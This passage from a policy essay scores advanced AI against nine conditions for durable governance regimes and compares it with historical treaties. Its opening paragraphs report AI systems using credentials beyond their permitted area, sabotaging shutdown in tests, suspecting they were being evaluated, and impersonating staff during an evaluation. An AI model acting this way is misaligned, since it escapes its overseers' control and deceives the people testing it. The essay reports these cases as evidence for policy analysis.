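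A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that anything like this happened. But it does make good results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the tests.

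Small changes to a test can also affect its result. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether OpenAI's o3 would let itself be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow it. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often this would happen in an office.

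Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from past data and known kinds of failure. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of, and propose limiting the computing used in training instead. Computing is easier to measure, but it is only an indirect measure of danger, and the limit needs constant revision as developers learn to do more with less computing.

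Testing can itself also cause harm. In October 2026, AI agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch staff, though they did not reach any private data. Biologists had a similar problem in 1974, when some experiments that might have measured a hazard could also have created it.

Advanced AI only partly meets the testability condition, because tests can detect many dangerous skills but predict behaviour poorly. If a test misses a danger, a company can switch off a closed model, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Yet the White House's voluntary review for cyber risk covers certain closed models but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

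## Does advanced AI meet the political and economic conditions?

Testing an AI model reduces a danger only if someone can make the developer act on the result. Companies may resist, customers may have no alternative product, rival governments may refuse to join, and experts may disagree about what the result means. The remaining four conditions cover these problems and are scored on the same scale as the technical ones.

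| Condition | Score | Closest historical case | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry support | Partly met | Genome-editing norm | Met if the leading companies jointly backed a binding law; not met if they broke their voluntary promises |
| Substitutes | Not met | Encryption controls | Partly met if narrower systems could do much of the same work at a similar price |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | BWC | Met if the United States and China accepted limits that each could check; not met if their talks collapsed |
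| Scientific agreement | Partly met | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Met if researchers agreed on the size of the main dangers; not met if they came to doubt that the dangers were real |

### What AI companies will accept

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to regulate his own industry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on aviation licensing. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers. Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what to test for.

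DuPont backed limits on CFCs partly because it wanted a rule that also bound its rivals, and this is the only one of its reasons that applies well to Anthropic. A federal law would cover OpenAI and Google too, and Anthropic already runs many tests of the kind it would require, so complying might cost Anthropic less than it would cost a newcomer. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A rule can benefit both the public and the company backing it, as the CFC phase-out did, but Amodei's support for these rules doesn't show that companies would accept one that made them give up their main product.

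Other companies have so far been more willing to make promises than to accept laws. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the two sides set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

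American nuclear companies listened to their own inspectorate partly because a federal regulator could close a plant. No law yet gives an agency similar power over a company that ignores its AI auditor. The accord also leaves out Amazon and every Chinese developer.

Advanced AI partly meets the condition of industry support, as the industry has spent money on both sides of the argument over binding rules. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Brockman's position may have shifted since he helped launch the fund, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he and Sam Altman have called for standards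 to keep people in control of the future.

### Three bills in Congress

Three serious proposals in Congress would turn such standards into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
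| Main power | Commerce Department can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Limits on how fast abilities grow | Yes | No | No |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit the growth of models' abilities or of the resources used to develop them, and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, about three times as long as open-weight models have recently needed to match closed ones at hacking.

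None of the bills would override stronger state laws. This may make them easier for states like California to accept, but it removes a reason for companies to support them, since a company would still have to follow each state's rules.

These bills' chances of passing are hard to judge. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democrats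 take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto what they pass.

### Could narrower systems replace general ones?

Narrow AI systems already do some jobs very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write a phishing email or break into a computer. If such systems could do most of what customers want, governments could restrict general models without giving up too much of AI's benefits.

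Narrow systems can't always replace general models, because customers pay for generality itself. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for a general model that handles all its tasks, while a narrow system costs $100,000 a year for each task. Narrow systems are cheaper for 10 tasks, at $1 million a year, but for 50 tasks they cost $5 million and still can't handle a task that nobody foresaw. They are a reasonable substitute in a factory that checks the same part all day, but a poor one for programming or research assistance.

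Another possible substitute is a general system that can't act on its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. It might replace general models in research, but many customers now buy agents to do the work for them. An older or weaker model is also a substitute. Anthropic used one when it rerouted risky requests to Claude Fable 5. Such a model is enough for most office work, but not for defending a network against attackers who have a newer one.

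No company is in DuPont's position of earning more from the substitute. Firms with rare data, such as hospitals and drug makers, might profit from a switch to narrow systems. The leading AI developers would probably lose out, because narrow systems are cheaper to build and would attract more competitors. They would have little reason to help a government find substitutes, so this condition is not met.

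### The United States and China

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua confirmed the agreement (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

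Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to introduce guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*.

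Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

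The pledge goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since neither government is known to want a machine to start a major operation by itself. The pledge would allow an AI system to pick every target as long as an officer approved the attack.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these limits to strain relations.

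American opponents of a treaty argue that China would gain from any limit because the United States is ahead. To see when this is right, suppose American companies are nine months ahead, both countries advance at the same speed, and a limit lasts for a year.

| Limit | Position after a year |
|---|---|
| None | United States nine months ahead |
| Both countries stop training stronger models | United States nine months ahead |
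| Both may advance, but only to the present American level | Level |
| Only the United States stops | China three months ahead |

China could gain on the United States if both accepted a ceiling on AI that China could catch up to, or if China cheated while the United States complied. It would not gain on the United States from a halt that both observed. Such a halt might suit the leader better than the follower, and the country behind has often been the one to object. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have preserved the American lead, and China refuses to join nuclear talks until the two largest nuclear powers make cuts. Whether an AI agreement would help China gain on the United States therefore depends mainly on verification and on where the ceiling is set.

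Amodei would rather start with a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade limits to make staying out less attractive. But any country could join that treaty by giving up CFCs, whereas members of Amodei's coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression, which China's government is unlikely to do. Denying chips may also become less effective over time. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

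This condition gets the most generous of the four scores. Both governments already regulate AI to some extent at home, and they have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. But neither backs an international limit that would bind its own companies, and someone who gives more weight to this lack of support could reasonably conclude that the condition is not met.

### What researchers agree on

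The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the closest equivalent to the scientific panels on ozone and climate. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, including nominees from 30 countries. They agreed that AI was already causing harm through scams and fake sexual images. They were divided on loss of control, which some considered implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

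*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, found a similar spread. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed on whether AI should advance faster or slower. Most of the invited researchers did not reply, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

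Agreement differs from one danger to another.

| Danger | Is it real? | How large is it? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking | Yes | Partly measured | Disputed: restrict the models, or give defenders wider access |
| Help with biological weapons | Probably | Disputed | Disputed: filter training data, restrict open weights, or screen orders for DNA |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Estimates range from almost none to human extinction | Disputed: test models, limit training, or halt it |

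Researchers also disagree about remedies because they disagree about what kind of technology AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect it to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They recommend making society more resilient, and warn that restricting AI to a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if the controls failed. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development within a few years will think resilience takes too long to build.

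Advanced AI partly meets the condition of scientific agreement. The United States restricted CFC aerosols when scientists agreed on how CFCs caused harm but not on how much. Agreement about hacking by AI has reached at least that stage, so the science is probably not the main obstacle to governing it. For loss of control, researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

### Can AI laboratories restrain themselves?

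On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted this and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

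The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. To see why the figure can be so small, suppose Anthropic has a one in four chance of being the first company to develop a dangerous capability, and a rival would follow ten days later. If Anthropic would have been first but waits 42 days, the world gains at most ten days, because the rival then gets there first. If Anthropic would not have been first, the world gains nothing. The average gain is therefore at most 2.5 days. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its own model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure.

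Several companies pausing together could gain much more time, but they might break competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, calling the companies' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The biologists who published the 1974 letter faced no such legal risk.

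AI laboratories also lack most of the conditions that helped those biologists:

- The group of leading companies is small, but new ones keep joining it.
- No common funder can withdraw their money, as the NIH could.
- Anthropic's delay is short and has an expected end, like the halt of 1974.
- The commercial reward for continuing is very large.
- Binding rules have not followed, although three bills propose them.

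Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence that one company will bear some cost than that the industry would keep to a longer halt.

### Adding up the nine scores

Advanced AI partly meets six of the nine conditions and fails to meet the other three: limited military utility, separable uses and substitutes. Counting each partly met condition as 0.5, as in the comparison of the twelve cases, gives 3 out of 9, or an average of 0.33. The table compares this average with each historical case's average over the conditions that apply to it.

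| Case | Average | Conditions not met | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation licensing | 0.94 | 0 | Durable |
| Blinding-laser ban | 0.92 | 0 | Durable |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.89 | 0 | Durable |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 0.75 | 1 | Temporary |
| CWC | 0.71 | 0 | Partial |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 0.61 | 0 | Temporary |
| NPT | 0.50 | 1 | Partial |
| Genome-editing norm | 0.50 | 3 | Partial |
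| Mine Ban Treaty | 0.42 | 2 | Partial |
| **Advanced AI** | **0.33** | **3** | – |
| Interwar submarine rules | 0.25 | 3 | Failed |
| Encryption controls | 0.22 | 5 | Temporary |
| BWC | 0.21 | 4 | Partial |

AI scores far below the durable regimes on a simple count. Disputes over single scores don't change this, because a one-step change moves the total by only half a point, and AI would need ten such improvements to match the Montreal Protocol. Among regimes below the durable group, though, the count predicts little. The BWC changed some behaviour even though it has the lowest average, and the Washington Naval Treaty has a high average but ended after 14 years.

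An unmet condition seems to make a durable regime unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one. No durable regime has an unmet condition, but four of the seven cases that do have one are graded partial. AI's particular combination of three unmet conditions is more worrying. Only the encryption controls and the interwar submarine rules failed to meet the same three, and neither lasted. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and all the scores rest on one person's judgement.

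A regime doesn't have to govern all of AI, however, and its scores depend on what it covers. The next table adds two narrower rules: a limit on very large training runs and a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

| Condition | Advanced AI in general | Very large training runs | AI launching nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Partly met | Met | Met |
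| Limited military utility | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Separable uses | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| Verifiable compliance | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Testable before release | Partly met | Partly met | – |
| Industry support | Partly met | Partly met | – |
| Substitutes | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Scientific agreement | Partly met | Partly met | – |
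| Average | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A limit on training runs does better because few companies can afford the largest ones and everyone could keep using existing and smaller models. Its average equals the NPT's. That fits *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), in which Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager expect self-governance to fail when the rewards for harmful behaviour outweigh the disapproval of peers, and national standards to weaken when countries compete. For powerful technologies with military uses, the only international model they find to have a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms on use.

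The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only while training stays expensive. As costs fall, more companies will be able to reach any fixed limit on training, so governments would have to keep revising it. Unlike a bomb, a model can be copied once its developer publishes the weights, so a training rule would also have to apply before the model exists.

Vermeer's comparison of four earlier technologies supports the same conclusion, because physical things proved easier to govern and AI is only partly physical. Chips and data centres resemble enrichment plants, but published weights are more like encryption software. Vermeer also considers agreement on norms important, and that came slowly even for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a poor start to relations between government and industry, and the September accord was a better one.

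The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons has the highest average because armed forces would give up little and civilians nothing. Officers can already make the launch decision, and leaders rarely want to hand over control of their most dangerous weapons. Some strategists see a use for automatic retaliation if an enemy's first strike might kill the leadership, so the military utility of AI launch is only partly limited. Nobody outside a country's command system could check compliance, but the blinding-laser ban lasted without inspectors because armies had little wish to break it. The ban would do nothing about hacking, biological weapons or the loss of control of other AI systems, the dangers Amodei wants tests to detect.
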